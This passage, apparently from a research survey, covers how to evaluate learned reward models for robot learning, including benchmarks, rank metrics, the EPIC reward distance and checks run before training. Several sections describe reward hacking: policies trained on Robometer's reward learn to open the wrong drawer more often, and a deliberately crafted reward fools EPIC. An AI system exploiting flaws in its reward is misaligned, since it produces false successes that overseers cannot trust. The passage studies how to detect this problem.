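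The success-failure gap is the difference between the average final scores of successes and failures. In the last example it is only 0.02, which reveals the problem. But averages can hide overlap between the scores of successes and failures. If every success scores 0.9, half of the failures score 0.9 and the other half score 0, the gap is fairly large, at 0.45, even though the model mistakes half of the failures for successes.

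Rank agreement and the gap usually depend only on final scores, so they don't test the rewards a robot would receive during an attempt. Adding up the scores of all frames isn't a good substitute because the sum can mainly reflect how long the attempt lasted, as *ProgressFlip* also points out.

### When the measures disagree

RoboFAC contains about 11,000 recordings of real and simulated robot failures and corrections, from 16 tasks and 53 scenes. Liang and colleagues further trained Robometer on these recordings, and also Qwen3-VL, the general VLM from which they had built Robometer.

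| Model | Correlation with time | Rank agreement τ | Success-failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, no further training | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL has learned that scores should rise during a video, but very little about whether the attempt worked. It does better than the original Robometer in the first column, but its τ of 0.10 means that, without ties, it puts only 55% of pairs in the right order, and its final scores for successes and failures are almost the same. The fine-tuned Robometer orders 90% of pairs correctly. Both models were fine-tuned on the same RoboFAC recordings, so the difference must come from Robometer's earlier training, which included comparisons and failed attempts.

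### Recordings with mistakes

A test that includes recordings in which progress goes backwards can expose a model that only tracks time. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark, ReSTEP. It contains 3,156 recordings (15.7 hours) of one type of robot either flipping parcels to show their labels or scanning medicine bottles before putting them in a basket. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Mistakes occur in 263 recordings, but every recording ends in success.

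A formula turns these marks into correct scores. During a mistake, progress falls as fast as it had been rising, but not below zero. If progress was at 0.40 and rising by 0.002 per frame when the robot dropped the bottle, a 50-frame mistake lowers it to 0.30. Afterwards it rises faster, so that it reaches the planned value by the end of the stage. The drop therefore depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much damage it does. Annotators using the Event2Reward scheme wouldn't count an empty grasp as a setback.

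Wang and colleagues compared SARM, the stage-based model, with their own model, REMORA, after training both on these scores. REMORA keeps a running memory of earlier frames and assigns probabilities to 201 levels of progress. It picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate, so the score doesn't jump between stages that look alike. The table gives the mean error in points out of 100 and the rank correlation with the correct scores. The researchers avoided the usual correlation with time because it penalises a model for correctly lowering its score.

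| Model | Parcels: error | Parcels: correlation | Bottles: error | Bottles: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.1 | 0.999 | 3.3 | 0.959 |
| REMORA, using the median level instead | 1.1 | 0.999 | 6.0 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 1.8 | 0.988 | 3.5 | 0.978 |

On the bottle task, where most of the mistakes occur, REMORA is slightly more accurate but SARM orders the frames better. Picking the closest likely level clearly helps there. However, the benchmark is an easy test of how models handle mistakes. In the test sets, one of the 196 parcel recordings and 25 of the 120 bottle recordings contain a mistake. Mistakes fill only about 3% of the annotated frames in the bottle data, so ignoring them would barely lower a model's score. The comparison also left out general reward models such as Robometer.

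*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos were chosen to cover cases where the usual signs of success can mislead: a movement that has no effect, an object in the wrong place, a result achieved and then lost, and a camera view that misses the decisive moment. The best models ranked finished attempts well enough to be used for choosing and filtering recordings. Within an attempt, scores followed the general course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task, and no model's output indicated that the decisive view was missing. RoboReward filtered finished attempts well but was the worst at detecting setbacks.

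### Changing the instruction, the robot and the camera

Another test keeps the video and changes the instruction. Liang and colleagues scored every video from a set of unfamiliar tasks with every instruction, then computed the share of the reward that went to matching pairs. If a matching pair gets 0.9 and two mismatched pairs get 0.3 each, the share is 60%. A model that ignored the instruction would reward all three pairs equally, for a share of 33%. Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs better than the other models.

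The instructions in such a test may be too easy to tell apart. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer on a simulated cabinet with several drawers. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It recognised the type of task but not the specified drawer.

To test learned rewards on unfamiliar robots and viewpoints, Liang and colleagues collected 976 recordings at three institutions. The recordings show six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from Robometer's training data. As with the RoboReward benchmark, an average score across the recordings can hide large differences between robots.

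### Do better scores lead to better policies?

In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on every benchmark used in *D&A* (2026), a paper on prompting general VLMs to score robots. Researchers disagree about whether such a lead produces better policies.

The best-known evidence that a reward model's accuracy predicts policy success comes from Lee and colleagues. They tested a base model and several versions of it saved during reward training. They measured each version's error on unseen attempts at three simulated tasks, then used each to train policies until these stopped improving. Accuracy and policy success correlated at 0.83. The versions ranged from barely trained to fully trained, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The result shows that replacing a poor reward model with a good one helps, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy can be used to choose between two good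 ones.

*Grana* (2026) uses offline reinforcement learning to compare four sources of reward on two robot tasks. On both tasks, policies trained with lower-error rewards succeeded at least as often as those trained with higher-error rewards, but each policy had only 20 trials on one task and 12 on the other.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found a looser connection. Reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences still produced similar policies across 12 offline learning tasks. Offline learning may hide such differences because it keeps the policy close to the recorded actions regardless of the reward.

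In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) tested adapted versions of Robometer on a real robot. They adapted it using failures from four sources: an operator guiding the arm through mistakes, a policy's own attempts, videos of people, and a simulated copy of the scene. They evaluated the adapted versions on 250 attempts that people had scored, then used them to train a policy on three tasks, with 20 trials per task.

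With the original Robometer as the reward, success at stacking cups fell from 45% to 5%. Some cups in the scene were already stacked, so the model predicted about 0.5 progress before the robot had moved any. Averaged over the three tasks, policies trained with the adapted versions succeeded in 60% to 73% of trials, compared with 40% for the original. But Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that test scores "only loosely predict RL success". For example, the version adapted with simulated failures gave a failed pouring attempt scores close to the original's, yet the policy trained with it succeeded in 60% of pouring trials, compared with 35% for the original.

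Zhang and colleagues argue in their July 2026 survey that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately. For example, a model that gives 0.5 for any firm grip on a towel and 1 for a finished fold measures progress crudely, but it can still teach a robot to grip. An accurate model may be unusable for control because it is too slow or too noisy, or because it gives too little guidance before the task is complete. A better policy doesn't prove that the reward is accurate either, since exploration, policy design and how people reset the scene also affect the result.

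These findings are compatible because large differences in accuracy tend to affect how well the policies perform, while small ones often don't, especially if the test contains few of the failures that the policy will come to favour.

### Testing on the policy's own attempts

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. On attempts by the starting policy, Robometer had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Most of these failures had achieved almost nothing, so they were easy to recognise. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, the chance was only 54%. Training on Robometer's reward then raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11, a problem that the overall accuracy and the success rate would not have revealed.

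The effect follows from how training shifts a policy. If a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength β holds the policy near its starting point, the best policy changes the frequency of each kind of attempt according to its reward r:

new frequency = old frequency × e^(r/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the frequencies add up to 1. The table applies this formula with β = 0.5, treating all attempts of one kind as if they earned the same average reward.

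| Outcome | Before training | Average reward | Formula | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

This β is a rough fit to the size of the change, so only the pattern counts as a prediction. Wrong-drawer attempts become more common even though they get slightly less reward than successes, because both get far more reward than the failures they replace.

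The formula also suggests a check before training. A person or a simulator sorts the starting policy's attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and the reward model scores them all. If the wrong-object failures earn more on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. Predictions from this check were right in all nine sets of training runs, and Luo and colleagues had made seven of the nine in advance. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. However, it was tried on only two simulated tasks, and it covers only kinds of failure that someone has thought of and that the starting policy already produces.

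### Training a new policy or comparing rewards directly

A more direct test is to train a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward and watch what it does. This can expose rewards that only worked for the policy they were learned with, as in the HalfCheetah experiments. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this test can mislead. The new policy may behave badly because the learning algorithm failed, even though the reward is right. It may also behave well under a wrong reward. For example, if a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still chooses A. If A later becomes impossible, the agent picks C, the user's last choice.

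Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), measures the distance between a learned reward and the true one without training a policy. Adding a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so EPIC first converts each reward into a form that removes any such term:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

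The capitals S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. For example, a towel is either unfolded (U) or folded (F), each equally likely to be drawn, and γ = 0.9. One reward gives 1 for every step that ends with the towel folded. The second adds shaping to the first, with Φ(F) = 1 and Φ(U) = 0.

| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Either one after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| U → U | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
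| U → F | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| F → U | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| F → F | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of steps. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Before conversion, the two rewards in the table correlate at 0.88. Afterwards they correlate at 1, so the distance is 0. Using a correlation also means that doubling every reward makes no difference.

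In a simulated maze, a reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and new policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. Two rewards learned by adversarial imitation had distances of 0.57 and 0.78. New policies trained on them did badly, although the policies trained alongside those rewards had done well. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the regret if the steps used to measure it cover those that the best policies under both rewards would take.

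The conversion is hard to apply to learned rewards because it needs scores for random combinations of states, such as a towel that is flat one moment and folded on the floor the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward is unreliable on steps so unlike its training data, and its method accounts for which states can actually come next. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, and defines distances that do. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where samples contain few of the possible steps.

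If a robot's reward combines a success signal with shaping from a progress model, EPIC removes the progress part completely, so it can't distinguish a progress model that speeds up learning from one that slows it down. All these distances also require the true reward, which exists for a simulator but not for a real towel. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a substitute trained on a large set of human labels.

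### Why no fixed test set is enough

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward almost everywhere, but it is higher near one spot on the far side of a wall than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's movements, the same as the true reward's measured distance from itself. On random movements it was 0.017, lower than for any of the four learned rewards they tested. Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only a mixture of expert and random movements visited the spot often enough to reveal the problem, raising the distance to 0.40.

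The researchers knew where the error in that maze was because they had put it there, but the locations of a video model's errors are unknown, and a larger test set is only a limited help. If a model produces no false successes in 1,000 failed attempts, its false success rate on such attempts is probably below 0.3%. A policy that fails 100,000 times during training could still encounter 300 false successes, and once training has made them more common, the 0.3% limit no longer applies.

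*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers rank agreement to the performance of a trained policy because rank agreement covers all the test attempts, not just those the reward ranks highest. But one mistake among the highest-ranked attempts can matter more than thousands of correct rankings lower down, as in the example of the towel draped over the camera.

Labelling the current policy's highest-scoring attempts, already listed as a way to collect data, also tests the reward as the policy changes. This test needs few labels. If one in ten of those attempts is a false success, a person who watches 30 of them chosen at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one false success.
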